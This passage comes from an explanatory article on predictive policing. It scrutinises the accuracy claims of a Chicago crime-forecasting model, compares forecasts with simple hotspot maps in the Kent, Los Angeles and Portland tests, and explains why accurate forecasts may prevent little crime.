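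Two other claims in the coverage go beyond the study. The press release describes forecasts a week in advance and says the model did just as well in seven other cities. But the forecasts for Austin, Detroit, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and San Francisco looked only three days ahead, and those for Atlanta six. Chattopadhyay, the senior author, told Cities Today that the tool could show where there was a high risk of a homicide in a week's time. But the model has no separate forecast for homicide, which it puts in one yes/no category with assault and battery, which are far more common.

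### Accuracy compared with predicting nothing

The team reported ordinary accuracy, the share of all cell-days forecast correctly, as 93% for property crime and 94% for violent crime. But a forecast that never predicted a crime would have been right on 93.0% of cell-days for property crime and 92.3% for violent crime.

The formula under the table explains why the two figures are so close. The reported accuracy is the highest value over all thresholds, including one so high that the model flags nothing. A model scored this way can't do worse than always predicting "no crime", so the lowest accuracy any model could have received for property crime in Chicago is 0.93.

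The other cities make the table harder to understand:

| Property crime | Cell-periods with a crime | Accuracy of always predicting "no crime" | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 7.0% | 93% | 93% |
| San Francisco | 12.8% | 87% | 80% |
| Philadelphia | 9.0% | 91% | 81% |
| Austin | 6.2% | 94% | 82% |
| Los Angeles | 5.5% | 95% | 83% |
| Atlanta | 4.5% | 95% | 84% |
| Detroit | 3.3% | 97% | 86% |

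In six of the seven cities, the model is less accurate than always predicting no crime, which the formula should rule out. Either the team did not search all thresholds, or the crime rates in the formula are not the ones they list. Since we don't know which, it seems best to ignore the accuracy figures.

### Precision at a usable threshold

Precision is more useful to a patrol commander. The published paper lists the false positive rate that goes with a recall of 80%, as a median over cells. For property crime in Chicago it is 32%. With a crime on 7.0% of cell-days,

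$$\text{Precision} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.07}{0.80 \times 0.07 + 0.32 \times 0.93} = \frac{0.056}{0.354} \approx 16\%$$

The same calculation for violent crime gives 17%. Random flags would be right 7% of the time, so the model's flags are right more than twice as often. Still, about five out of six of the model's flags are false alarms. At this threshold the model would flag about 780 of the 2,205 cells every day, and about 125 of the flagged cells would have a property crime. Each cell has about four times the area of a Los Angeles box, and the Los Angeles police mapped 20 boxes in a division.

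The paper's own precision figures are much higher, at 0.43 for property crime and 0.46 for violent crime, though these are again maxima over all thresholds. The team does not list recall at the threshold where precision peaks, but the base rate gives an idea of it. For precision to reach 43% when 7% of days have a crime, recall has to be about ten times the false positive rate. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the crime-free days, it would catch only about 10% of the crime days. A reader who sees "80% sensitivity" and "0.43" in neighbouring columns could easily assume that the model achieves both at once.

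The paper's text also reports a median recall of 78% with a false positive rate below 20%. That would make precision at least 23% rather than 16%, but it is hard to reconcile with the table. Flagging a random 9% of the remaining cell-days would raise recall from 78% to 80% and the false positive rate from 20% to about 27%, yet the table has 32%. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The 78% could refer to crime of any type, which the model predicts slightly better, and medians over cells need not line up like points on a single ROC curve. The paper does not give enough detail to tell.

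### Hits within a day

All these scores depend on what counts as a correct prediction. The team counted a positive prediction as correct if a crime occurred in the cell on the predicted day, the day before or the day after. A forecast made on the 1st for the 8th counts as correct if a crime occurs on the 7th, 8th or 9th.

Rotaru and colleagues call their approach "flexible" but do not explain how they scored the days without a flag. In the earlier example of a tolerance window, random predictions could get an AUC of 0.5 or 0.75 depending on that rule, and a score of 0.87 is much less impressive if chance is 0.75. The supplement to the published paper, *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, by Huang, Rotaru and colleagues, has pseudocode for building the model but none for scoring it. The documentation by ZeD@UChicago names the scoring program, "flexroc",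 and a setting for the width of the window with a default of 1, but does not give the rule for negatives.

The team's simple baseline models had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.71. If random guessing scored 0.75, all of them would be worse than random. That could happen, because flags on consecutive days have overlapping windows and cover less than scattered ones. But it seems more likely that random guessing scored 0.5, at least for the baselines. If the team scored the network by the same rule, the network's lead over the baselines is real.

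The three-day window also raises the base rate, from 7% of days to about 20% of windows. At that base rate, precision rises from 16% to about 38%, but random flags would be right 20% of the time. For a commander who sends a car on the predicted day, the 16% figure is the relevant one.

The scoring rule deserves attention because the result would be remarkable if taken literally. With 78% recall and a 20% false positive rate, the same two-block area would have a 23% chance of a property crime on flagged days and a 2% chance on other days, and the model would distinguish them a week ahead. Crime on a given block may really vary that much from day to day. Some of the variation is probably an ordinary weekly pattern, which the team shows the model picks up, and some may come from the scoring.

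### What the model had to beat

The comparison models were of a type called ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own latest values. Each used only the history of the cell it was predicting, looking back five or ten steps. Rotaru and colleagues report these mean AUCs for Chicago:

| Model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Granger network, by crime type | 0.87 |
| ARIMA, 10 steps back, differenced once | 0.71 |
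| ARIMA, 5 steps back, differenced once | 0.70 |
| ARIMA, 10 steps back, differenced twice | 0.69 |
| ARIMA, 5 steps back, differenced twice | 0.67 |

These baselines are weak. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous day, which helps with series that have a trend, such as prices, but a string of zeros with an occasional one has little trend to remove. The models that look back five days don't use data from the same weekday a week earlier. The network could use 60 days of history from every cell in the study, so it is unclear whether the distant cells contributed to its lead or the longer history alone explains it. The team suggests both as possible reasons for the poor ARIMA results. A fairer test would have given each cell's own model 60 days of history and a weekday term, or run the aftershock model on the same data. The team calls the baselines naive and presents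 them as a yardstick, which is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake them for the methods police forces already use.

Because each of these AUCs is computed within a single place, the 0.87 is also not evidence that the model would choose better cells on a given night than a map of last year's crime would.

The comparisons with other researchers' models are even looser. The team compared its AUC of about 0.9 with the 0.833 of a deep learning model of Chicago. Li and colleagues list an AUC for each location as an advantage of their own method, so the other score is probably pooled across locations, and a model can raise a pooled AUC by identifying the busy places. The team also compared its accuracy of over 90% with the 75.6% of a model that predicts how many crimes each police beat will have the next day. A beat covers about a square mile, and predicting the number of crimes there is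 harder than answering yes or no for a small cell where the answer is "no" 93% of the time.

Li and colleagues made their strongest claim against the aftershock model, comparing their 78% recall with its 10% or less. They noted that it had no matching false positive figure, but the number of flagged boxes allows a good estimate. Mohler and colleagues flagged 20 boxes, at most 1.3% of the Southwest division, so the false positive rate could hardly have exceeded 1.3%. The Chicago model needed a rate of up to 20% to reach 78% recall. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't appear in the published paper.

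### PEI values close to 1

The published paper also reports PAI and PEI scores for each city, with PEI "approaching 1.0". By the usual definition, this would mean that the model found almost as many crimes as the best possible choice of cells with the same total area. Performance that good would be astonishing, and odd for a model with a precision of 16%.

The team divides the PAI achieved by the highest PAI achievable "by the same algorithm", whereas the usual PEI divides it by the PAI of a perfect forecast. Suppose a perfect forecast would have a PAI of 200 and a mediocre model never gets above 20 at any threshold. If the threshold it uses gives a PAI of 19, the usual PEI is 0.095 and the Chicago version is 0.95. On that reading, a value near 1 shows that the team set the model up about as well as it could, but not how good the model is.

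The definition of PEI is only a few words long, so the team may have computed the usual ratio and described it loosely. Either way, scoring periods of 7 to 100 days would push PEI up, because it rises when the flagged area is large and nearly every flagged cell has some crime in the period. The team also reports beating the best entry in the Portland forecasting contest in 119 of 120 comparisons, but those comparisons have separate problems.

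### Critics and replies

The economist Gary Smith, writing in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Predict Crime a Week in Advance?*, objects that the contestants in Portland forecast crimes that had not yet happened, whereas the Chicago team made its predictions five years later. Outsiders can't know how often the team adjusted the model to fit the past better. The same concern applies to other cities, because the team chose the cell size and time step separately for each city to maximise predictive performance, and the cut-off for quiet cells ranges from 2% to 5%. If the team made any of those choices after looking at test scores, the scores are somewhat too high. The stable results across four years in Chicago are some reassurance, though the same team produced all of them with the same settings.

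In *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, a commentary in the same journal, Papachristos (2022) accepts that the tool predicts crime more accurately than earlier ones, but warns that such models could do more harm than good unless researchers take care. Techdirt's *University Of Chicago Researchers Think They’ve Built A Better Pre-Crime Mousetrap* argues that predictions based on records of biased policing will lead to more biased policing, and that the promised fall in crime never seems to happen.

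Nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of the accuracy figures, although the data are public and the code is open. *Watching the Watchers*, a post about the paper from the authors' side, says that anyone with a moderately powerful computer could replicate the results. That seems optimistic, because fitting the Chicago model took about 200,000 core-hours, or almost ten months on a single 28-core machine. Re-scoring the finished forecasts would take far less computation and would settle the question about negatives.

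Much of this criticism is possible only because of what the team chose to publish. The 2021 preprint had a table with just AUC and accuracy. In the final paper, the team added false positive rates, precision, PAI and PEI, and noted that an algorithm can have a high AUC and still do badly on PAI or PEI. They also acknowledge that recorded crime reflects who reports and where police look, and doubt that any statistical correction could remove the resulting bias.

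In the university's press release, Chattopadhyay cautions that the model's accuracy is no reason to send police to swarm the neighbourhoods it flags. The paper warns that good predictions used with good intentions can still lead to over-policing. This is a change from 2019, when Li and colleagues recommended that police with limited resources give priority to the peaks of the daily risk map.

By 2022 the team was presenting the model mainly as a way to audit the police. They raised the crime rates in the model's input by up to 10% and looked at the arrests it predicted for a week later. Predicted arrests rose by about 15% in the better-off parts of Chicago and fell by over 30% in the rest, which the team interprets as police moving resources to wealthier neighbourhoods when crime goes up. Real arrest records showed a similar pattern when crime rose from winter to summer. For *Evidence of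 What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people about this finding, mostly from the Chicago area, including community organisers, researchers, police and officials. Some wanted to use it to distribute patrols more fairly, and others to argue against predictive policing altogether.

### No patrol was part of the test

Chattopadhyay describes the model as a simulator that can show what happens if enforcement increases in some part of the city. It can't show the effect of adding patrols, because the team had records of crimes and arrests but, as they acknowledge, none of where officers were. In the simulations, they change the number of crimes or arrests in the input and see how the forecast responds. Like the aftershock model, the network can't distinguish a cell where patrols prevented crime from one that had little crime for other reasons.

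In the early version's simulations, adding property crimes to the input reduced the number of violent crimes that the model predicted. Li and colleagues took this as support for "broken windows" policing, the idea that cracking down on minor offences prevents serious ones, reasoning that recording more minor offences would have the same effect as adding them to the input. But the model had learned only which records tend to follow which. The published paper acknowledges that nobody can infer causes from these data.

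Ziosi and Pruss wrote in 2024 that no police department had deployed the algorithm. Nobody has yet sent officers to the areas it flags and measured crime afterward, so its effect on crime is unknown.

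## How forecasts compare with simple hotspot maps

Police forces mapped past crime long before they could buy forecasts, and a spreadsheet is enough to count last year's burglaries in each grid cell. Forecasting software is worth paying for only if the cells it picks go on to have noticeably more crime than the cells with the highest counts. The most useful evidence on this comes from silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles and a forecasting contest in Portland.

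### The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the aftershock model against police crime analysts. Each day, the algorithm and an analyst separately chose twenty 150-metre boxes in each police district for each of two 12-hour shifts. The analysts' task was to capture as many crimes as possible in their boxes.

The Kent tests ran in Maidstone and Sevenoaks from January to April 2013. Officers did not receive the boxes, so the researchers could score the algorithm's set and the analyst's set on the same 58 days and crimes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, from May 2012 to January 2013, a random draw decided each day which set officers received. The researchers scored each set only on the 117 days when officers had the other one. Patrols could still have affected the score where the two sets coincided, but only about 9% of the boxes did.

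The analysts used different methods. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and placed boxes mainly near the homes, workplaces and associates of known prolific offenders. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours and placed boxes on small clusters of crimes, using maps of crimes from the past seven days.

After the tests, the researchers also scored two simple maps that rank cells by the number of crimes in the past three or seven days.

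| Crimes inside the 20 boxes | Maidstone | Sevenoaks | Southwest, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 9.8% (60 of 615) | 6.8% (39 of 576) | 4.7% (46 of 986) |
| Analyst | 6.8% (42 of 615) | 4.0% (23 of 576) | 2.1% (20 of 933) |
| Seven-day count map | 6.2% (38 of 615) | 3.5% (20 of 576) | 2.9% (27 of 933) |
| Three-day count map | 2.9% (18 of 615) | 3.0% (17 of 576) | 1.8% (17 of 933) |

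The algorithm's boxes contained a share of crime 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the share in the analysts' boxes. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. The researchers used one-tailed tests, and neither Kent district's result alone would be significant in a two-tailed test at the usual 5% level, but across the two districts the algorithm had 99 hits and the analyst had 65.

The analysts were a fairly weak benchmark, though. In all three places, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a map of the previous seven days' crime, and in Los Angeles the map did slightly better. Depending on the district, 8% to 19% of the cells the analysts chose had no crime during the experiment. The algorithm also beat the map, by a factor of 1.6 in Maidstone and Southwest and nearly 2 in Sevenoaks.

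### Most of the boxes stayed where they were

Mohler and colleagues also measured how often the boxes in Southwest moved. On average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, 75% were still there after 15 days and 62% after 30 days. With 20 boxes, the algorithm replaced about one every two days. In contrast, 27% of the analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 3% after 30 days.

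These figures are surprising for software marketed for finding short-lived hotspots. If recent crimes had determined the ranking, as they did for box B in the earlier example, the list would have changed every few days as boosts appeared and faded. A list this stable must come mostly from the background rates, which are based on a year of crime data. The algorithm seems to have marked mainly long-standing hotspots, while the analyst moved from one recent cluster to the next and predicted less than half as much crime.

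The aftershock term may still have helped. Some of the 38% of boxes that changed within a month may have been real short-lived hotspots, and they may have had more than their share of the hits. But a one-year count map would also change somewhat over a month, because its window moves and many cells have nearly equal counts. Nobody has published how many of the 46 hits in Southwest fell in new boxes and how many fell in boxes that had been on the list for weeks, which would help show whether the term made a difference.

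### The missing one-year map

The researchers did not test the algorithm against a map of crime counts over the past year, which is the obvious comparison. They used the short maps to find out how the analysts worked, comparing the analysts' choices with count maps of up to 28 days. The algorithm used 365 days of records, 52 times as many as the seven-day map. Some of its lead must come from this longer record, which a count map could also use. The length of the record seems to matter, since extending the count map from three days to seven improved its results in all three districts in the table and doubled its hits in Maidstone.

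A one-year map would have been easy to add because it is a special case of the aftershock model. With $\theta$ set to zero, past crimes trigger nothing, and each box's score is simply

$$\lambda_n = \mu_n = \frac{\text{crimes in box } n \text{ over the past 365 days}}{365}$$

This score ranks boxes in the same order as last year's crime count. Comparing the forecasts with and without aftershocks would show how much the aftershocks add.

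In their discussion, Mohler and colleagues point out that a map of chronic hotspots is a sub-model of their own model. They cite two retrospective studies, one of robbery and one of homicide, in which statistical models significantly outperformed standard hotspot maps. They also cite earlier work in which the aftershock model outperformed kernel density estimation, the usual method for drawing crime heat maps, which spreads each past crime over the area around it and adds up the results.

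These studies are some evidence that a good model can beat a long-term map. But they used historical data, and the two on robbery and homicide concern crimes that the Los Angeles test left out. The robbery study also used a different kind of model. Mohler and colleagues describe comparisons on historical data as "sterile conditions" and present their live test as an improvement, but their only comparison with the one-year map used historical data.

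### The Portland contest

The National Institute of Justice designed its 2017 contest partly to compare commercial forecasting products with methods from other fields. Contestants received almost a million records of calls to the Portland police from March 2012 onwards. They had until 28 February 2017 to submit forecast maps for periods of one week, two weeks, one month, two months or three months, all starting the next day.

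The contest covered four categories of calls: burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls together. The categories were broader than their names suggest. Car theft included calls about recovered stolen cars, and street crime included threats, disturbances and vice. The contest therefore measured how well people could forecast the locations of calls, which only partly overlap with those of recorded crimes.

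In the National Institute of Justice's *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, contestants drew their own grid, with each cell no smaller than a 250-by-250-foot square and no larger than a 600-by-600-foot one. They could flag at most 0.75 square miles, about 0.5% of the police district. For each of the 20 combinations of crime category and forecast period, one prize went to the highest prediction accuracy index (PAI) and another to the highest prediction efficiency index (PEI). Students, small teams and large businesses competed in separate divisions, so there were 120 prizes, worth up to $1.2 million in total. According to the challenge's web page, five students, 42 small teams and 15 large businesses competed.

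The contest was a much stricter test than most published studies because entrants had to submit their forecasts before anyone could know the outcomes. But the rules set no baseline that an entry had to beat, so winning showed only that an entry did better than the others. Contestants also submitted each forecast once, for a period of at least a week, so the contest could not show whether updating a map every day or every shift is worthwhile.

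*NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* (Hunt, 2018) reports that no algorithm did well in all categories and periods. Burglary was hard to forecast over short periods, which Hunt attributes to a lower chance of repeat and near-repeat burglaries than of other repeat crimes. This is a problem for the theory behind many place forecasts, which relies heavily on near-repeat burglaries.

### How simple entries did

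One of the most successful entries was a refined count of past calls. Bogucki, Milczek and Miziuła, in *A simple crime hotspot forecasting algorithm*, describe how they gave every past call a weight and flagged the cells with the highest totals. The weight of a call that is *a* days old is

$$w = e^{-Aa}\,(1 + B s)$$

where *s* is 1 if the call came on the same calendar dates as the forecast period and 0 otherwise. *A* sets how quickly old calls lose importance. At *A* = 0.01, for example, a call from 70 days ago counts half as much as one from today. *B* gives extra weight to calls from the same season in earlier years. Two further settings spread part of each call's weight to eight points around it, so that a call near the edge of a cell also counts a little for the cell next door. The model has no aftershocks and uses no data on weather, income or bus stops.

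Because the calculation was fast, the team could try a huge number of grids and settings on past data and keep the best. They did not know which score to aim for in each category, so they chose by tossing a coin.

They won eight prizes in the large-business division, one fewer than each of the two leading teams. Seven of the eight were in the categories with the most calls, and in those seven their forecasts were the best across all three divisions, while the runner-up had four overall wins. The table compares their PAI for all calls with that of the better of two models by Mohler and Porter, whose team was one of the two leaders in the large-business division.

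| All calls, PAI | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted counts (Bogucki and colleagues) | 62.35 | 61.37 | 60.53 |
| Better of two machine-learning models (Mohler and Porter) | 59.5 | 59.4 | 58.8 |

The gaps are only 3% to 5%. Every team used its own grid, so Bogucki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the counting or the search for a good grid made the difference. Still, these results give little reason to think that busy places need a complicated model.

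The comparison is less clear for rare crimes. The team won their eighth prize for forecasting burglary over three months, but they attribute it to luck because the city had only 268 burglaries, which they think is too few for any model to forecast credibly. They say the same of the shorter burglary forecasts and of car theft forecasts over a month or less.

Mohler and Porter's models also relied mostly on counts but used them in more elaborate formulas. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the number of calls in each cell over the last two or three months, over several earlier periods and in previous springs. For street crime, the counts from six to 14 months earlier mattered most to the forecast, and counts from the latest months mattered about half as much. Part of the difference arises because the longer period contains more calls, but the result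 is still consistent with the stable boxes in Los Angeles.

### What a more complex model added

Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues made the most direct comparison after the contest ended. Their full model, with settings tuned on earlier years, combined heat maps of several past periods with a flexible statistical surface fitted over the city. They compared it with an ordinary heat map of a single past period, using settings common among crime analysts. The full model had the higher PEI in 18 of 20 forecasts, by 0.16 on average. The areas flagged by the ordinary heat map often contained no car thefts or burglaries, although it did better than the full model on burglary over two and three months.

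Flaxman and colleagues then removed the statistical surface and kept the tuned heat maps. The full model was still better than the tuned heat maps alone in 75% of forecasts, but by only 0.05 on average. So roughly two thirds of the improvement over an ordinary heat map came from using several past periods and choosing the settings carefully. They conclude that simple, well-tuned models can provide many of the benefits of complex ones, and that many police forces probably use maps that are less accurate than they could be.

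*Analysis and Prediction of Call For Service Data* (Koontz, 2017) shows how weak an untuned heat map can be. Koontz mapped the 2016 calls using MATLAB's default settings and flagged 83 cells for car theft. Those cells contained 59 of the year's 2,487 calls, while the 83 busiest cells contained 349. The heat map smoothed the data so much that most individual hotspots disappeared.

Koontz knew this but kept the smoothed map because he worried that picking the busiest cells of one year would overfit, meaning it would pick up chance patterns from that year. His worry was reasonable, since some of the 349 must have been chance clusters that would not recur. But in his own check on January 2017, the smoothed map caught only 4 of 287 calls, and he didn't publish the same check for the busiest cells.

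Koontz still won a share of a prize because his map tied with seven others for the best PEI among small teams forecasting one-week burglary. Portland had 20 burglaries that week, so capturing even one would have raised a map's score substantially. In the student division, four entrants tied on both PAI and PEI for burglary over one and two weeks. Their maps probably captured no burglaries, since PAI depends on the exact area flagged and four nonzero scores would be unlikely to match.

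Lee, O and Eck present the simplest method in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*. Using an Excel workbook, they look for places that are consistently hotspots and then consider the number of crimes in the most recent periods. They report high accuracy in Portland and Cincinnati, and suggest that researchers should reconsider earlier forecasting models. In an earlier report on the method, Lee and colleagues forecast a month at a time and planned to try shorter periods later, so that report isn't evidence about daily forecasts.

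### The Chicago team's late entry

The Chicago team claims to have beaten the best contest entries in 119 of 120 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than winning the contest because, as Gary Smith objected, the outcomes were already known. Even a team that never tuned its model to those months could see its score before deciding whether to publish.

Mohler and Porter's results show how much contestants lost by having to choose a model before they knew the outcomes. For each category, Mohler and Porter submitted whichever of their two models they expected to do better, based on the spring of 2016. The other model got the higher PAI in 11 of the 20 categories. For burglary over two weeks, the submitted model predicted the locations of one of 41 burglaries and the other predicted two, so choosing afterwards would have doubled their score in that category. Most of the other differences were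 small, but small differences decided much of the contest.

The Chicago team may also have had more data than the contestants. It lists a nine-day forecast horizon for Portland. If its forecasts for late May used records up to the middle of the month, they drew on about eleven weeks of calls that no contestant had seen, but the paper doesn't describe the procedure in enough detail to be sure.

The number 120 is also less impressive than it looks. It matches the number of prizes, which suggests that the team made the same 40 comparisons against the winners of each of the three divisions. One division had five entrants, all high school or undergraduate students, and some of its winning burglary maps probably captured no burglaries.

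### Choosing a fair baseline

The right baseline for a forecast depends on what a police force wants to know. If it wants to know whether the software would improve on its current practice, the right comparison is with its own analysts, as in Kent. The software did better there and also saved the analyst several hours a day. If the force wants to know whether the software is worth its price, it has to compare the software with the best free alternative. The results from Portland suggest that this is a count of a year or more of past crime, with somewhat more weight on recent months. A three-day map or a heat map with default settings is too weak a baseline.

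The baseline should use the same years of data, types of crime, cell size and number of flagged cells as the forecast. If the developer tunes the software on past data, the baseline's window and weights need tuning on the same data. Cell size matters because, as Hunt points out, smaller cells raise PAI by themselves, and a force that switched to them could mistake the increase for progress.

Both methods should then forecast the same shifts, in a silent test or at least with forecasts sealed in advance, because scoring them on the same crimes reduces the number of crimes needed to detect a difference. Suppose that in Southwest a one-year map would catch 4.0% of crimes and the algorithm 4.7%. If the researchers scored the two on different days, as they did with the analyst, they would need about 13,000 crimes for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more than four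 years of days for each. If they scored both on the same days, the crimes in boxes that both maps flag would cancel out. If 2% of crimes fell in boxes that only one map flagged, about 3,200 crimes would be enough, which is roughly a year in that division.

A year-long test would not take much longer than the Los Angeles test did, and the software already estimates the background rates needed for it. But with a gain of 0.7 percentage points, only about one more crime would fall inside the boxes every 17 days, and the force would have to decide whether that was worth the cost of the subscription.

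## Why an accurate forecast may prevent little crime

If a crime happened in a flagged box, patrols had a chance to prevent it. But crime records can't show whether a patrol would have succeeded, however well the forecast fits them, because they don't include what would have happened in the same box under a different patrol decision.

### Two possible outcomes for each cell

Statisticians describe the problem with two numbers for each cell and shift. $Y(0)$ is the number of crimes that will happen if police do only what they usually do there, and $Y(1)$ is the number if they also send a patrol because of the forecast. The patrol prevents $Y(0) - Y(1)$ crimes.

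The police see only one of the two numbers. If they send the patrol, they see $Y(1)$ but not the counterfactual, $Y(0)$. Statisticians call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of outcomes to analyse software that advises judges, hospitals and schools.

For a cell with at most one crime per shift, there are three main cases:

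| Crime without a patrol? | Crime with a patrol? | What the patrol achieves | What officers on patrol see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | No crime |
| Yes | No | Prevents a crime | No crime |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | A crime |

When police patrol a street that a tool has flagged and no crime occurs, officers can't tell whether the patrol deterred a crime or none was going to happen. Both cases count as false alarms in a precision score, and the prediction counts as correct only if a crime occurs despite the patrol.

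It is possible to estimate the average effect over many cells, but ordinary patrol records are poor material for it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the usual conditions, and patrol records are likely to break all of them:

- Similar cells must sometimes get a patrol and sometimes not. If police always patrol the top 20 boxes and never the rest, there is nothing to compare the top 20 with.
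- Among cells that look alike in the data, the choice of which to patrol must be as good as random. A commander who sends a car because of a tip-off is using information that the data lack.
- A patrol in one cell must not change crime in another. Displacement and diffusion of benefits both do exactly that.

Random assignment of patrols solves the first two problems. The third remains, so researchers also have to count crime in the surrounding streets.

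### Ranking by risk and ranking by effect

Forecasting software ranks cells by expected crime, which is at best an estimate of $Y(0)$. To prevent as much crime as possible, a force would rank them by the expected value of $Y(0) - Y(1)$. The two rankings can differ, as in this invented example:

| | Apartment block | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crimes per shift without a patrol | 0.10 | 0.06 |
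| Share of them that a patrol deters | 10% | 40% |
| Expected crimes prevented per patrolled shift | 0.010 | 0.024 |

Perhaps most burglaries in the apartment block happen out of sight of the street, while anyone breaking into a car in the car park can see a patrol coming. A perfect forecast would still rank the apartment block first because more crime happens there, and this ranking would improve its AUC, recall and PAI. But a patrol in the car park would prevent more than twice as much crime as one at the apartment block.

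If patrols deter the same share of crime everywhere, the two rankings are identical. Ranking by risk also works well when risk varies much more than deterrence does. In the earlier example, a busy cell was 36 times as risky as a quiet one, and differences in deterrence are unlikely to outweigh that. A crime map is therefore a reasonable guide to which parts of a city need patrols at all. Among the few dozen riskiest cells, expected crime rates differ much less, so differences in deterrence could easily matter more. Forecasting software is supposed to rank these same cells better than a simple map does.

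Prediction alone is enough to guide a decision when the effect of the action is already known. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from a 2015 paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, since umbrellas are known to keep people dry. The 2015 paper contrasts this with a rain dance during a drought, where the decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

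Some police decisions depend mainly on a forecast. A dispatcher who wants cars close to the next emergency call, for example, needs to know where calls will come from, because a closer car usually arrives sooner. Preventive patrol is meant to stop crimes from happening, so deciding where to send it also requires knowing how much it would reduce crime in each place, which probably varies.

The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues tested the two kinds of targeting in a field experiment that encouraged students to renew their financial aid. Choosing the students least likely to renew, the equivalent of ranking by risk, worked badly. Targeting students with a middling chance of renewing worked better, presumably because a reminder was more likely to change what they did.

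There are still good reasons to rank by risk. Raji and colleagues point out that risk is easier to estimate and that helping the worst-off first is a legitimate aim. People on the street with the most burglaries may have the strongest claim to a patrol, even if the patrol would prevent more crime elsewhere.

Estimating how much patrols reduce crime in a single cell is close to impossible. For the car park, the force would need about 1,300 shifts with a patrol and 1,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 40% drop in crime. At two shifts a day, that would take over three and a half years. In practice, a force could only estimate the effect for types of place, such as car parks in general.

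### The most that a forecast could prevent

The share of a city's crime that patrols prevent in the flagged cells is the product of two other shares:

$$\frac{\text{crimes prevented in flagged cells}}{\text{all crimes without patrols}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{crimes in flagged cells without patrols}}{\text{all crimes without patrols}}}_{R} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{crimes prevented in flagged cells}}{\text{crimes in flagged cells without patrols}}}_{d}$$

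The first factor, $R$, is the recall at the number of cells that police can patrol. It has to come from a silent test, because patrols change the count. The second, $d$, is the share of crime that patrols deter in those cells. Adding the effect on other places and times gives

$$\text{share of crime prevented} \approx R \times d + s$$

where $s$ is the net spillover as a share of all crime. It is positive if benefits spread to nearby streets and negative if crime moves there.

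In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's 20 boxes had a recall of 4.7% in the silent test. For deterrence, one available figure is 31%, which Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated for property crime where marked cars patrolled in Philadelphia, although the estimate was not statistically significant. Together they give

$$0.047 \times 0.31 \approx 1.5\%$$

Of the 986 crimes in the silent test, that would be about 14 prevented over 117 days, or one every eight days.

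Without spillover outside the boxes, patrols can't prevent a larger share of crime than the recall, even if they deter every crime in the boxes. For Southwest, that limit is 4.7%. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% across the three Los Angeles divisions they studied. A reduction that large would need a lot of spillover, unless chance explains part of it.

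Spillover could matter as much as the direct effect. Suppose that each of a box's eight neighbours has half as much crime as the box itself, and that patrolling the box deters 5% of the neighbours' crime. The extra crime prevented would equal 8 × 0.5 × 5% = 20% of the crime in the flagged boxes, or 0.9% of the division's crime, raising the total prevented from 1.5% to 2.4%. If the same amount of crime moved into the neighbouring boxes instead, the total would fall to about 0.5%, with no change in the silent-test score.

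The formula also shows how much the software improves on a simpler method. A seven-day count map had a recall of 2.9% in Southwest, so the same patrols would have prevented about 0.9% of crime using it. The algorithm would have prevented about another 0.6% of crime, or five or six crimes in 117 days. The difference would be smaller if the count map were more accurate.

A force can also raise $d$ by giving officers more time in each box or better tactics. Doubling $d$ prevents as much crime as doubling the recall, $R$. Sending the same officers to twice as many boxes raises $R$ but probably lowers $d$, because each box gets half the patrol time.

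Perdomo (2024) and others have studied the relative value of prediction, which compares the benefit of better predictions with the benefit of expanding access to a service. Raji and colleagues summarise this work as showing that expanding access often improves outcomes more than better predicting who needs the service. In policing, expanding access means adding patrol hours. These cost far more than software, so the general result doesn't settle which a police force should buy, but accuracy scores leave out this comparison.

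### Why successful patrols lower the score

Patrols that work remove correct predictions from the records. If patrols deter a share $d$ of the crime in flagged boxes and crime elsewhere stays the same, the recall falls from $R$ to

$$R' = \frac{R\,(1-d)}{1 - R\,d}$$

With the figures above, recall would fall from 4.7% to 3.3%. If patrols deterred every crime in the boxes, recall would be zero, the same as for a forecast that always chose the wrong places. If officers ignored the forecast, its recall would not fall.

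Mohler and colleagues expected this and ran silent tests to avoid it. In Southwest, they could compare days when officers had the algorithm's boxes with days when they didn't. The boxes contained 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) on days without the extra patrols and 38 of 981 (3.9%) on days with them. If we take these figures at face value, patrols reduced crime in the boxes by about 18%.

But a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if patrols had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% fall in crime in the boxes to a 28% rise. The analysts' boxes had a recall of 2.1% without patrols and 2.2% with them, which Mohler and colleagues take as a sign that patrols had little effect there. That comparison is even less certain because it is based on only 20 and 21 crimes.

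The same problem affects the next forecast, because the software is trained on records that already reflect the effect of patrols. Suppose a car park would have 11 crimes a year without patrols and a nearby street would have 8. The software flags the car park, patrols deter 40% of its crime, and the year's records show 6.6 crimes there on average. The street now ranks higher, so patrols move there and crime returns to the car park, even though every forecast matched the records.

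*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how automated decisions change the data behind later ones, distinguishes balancing feedback loops, which resist change, from reinforcing ones, which push a system further in the same direction. The car park is an example of a balancing loop.

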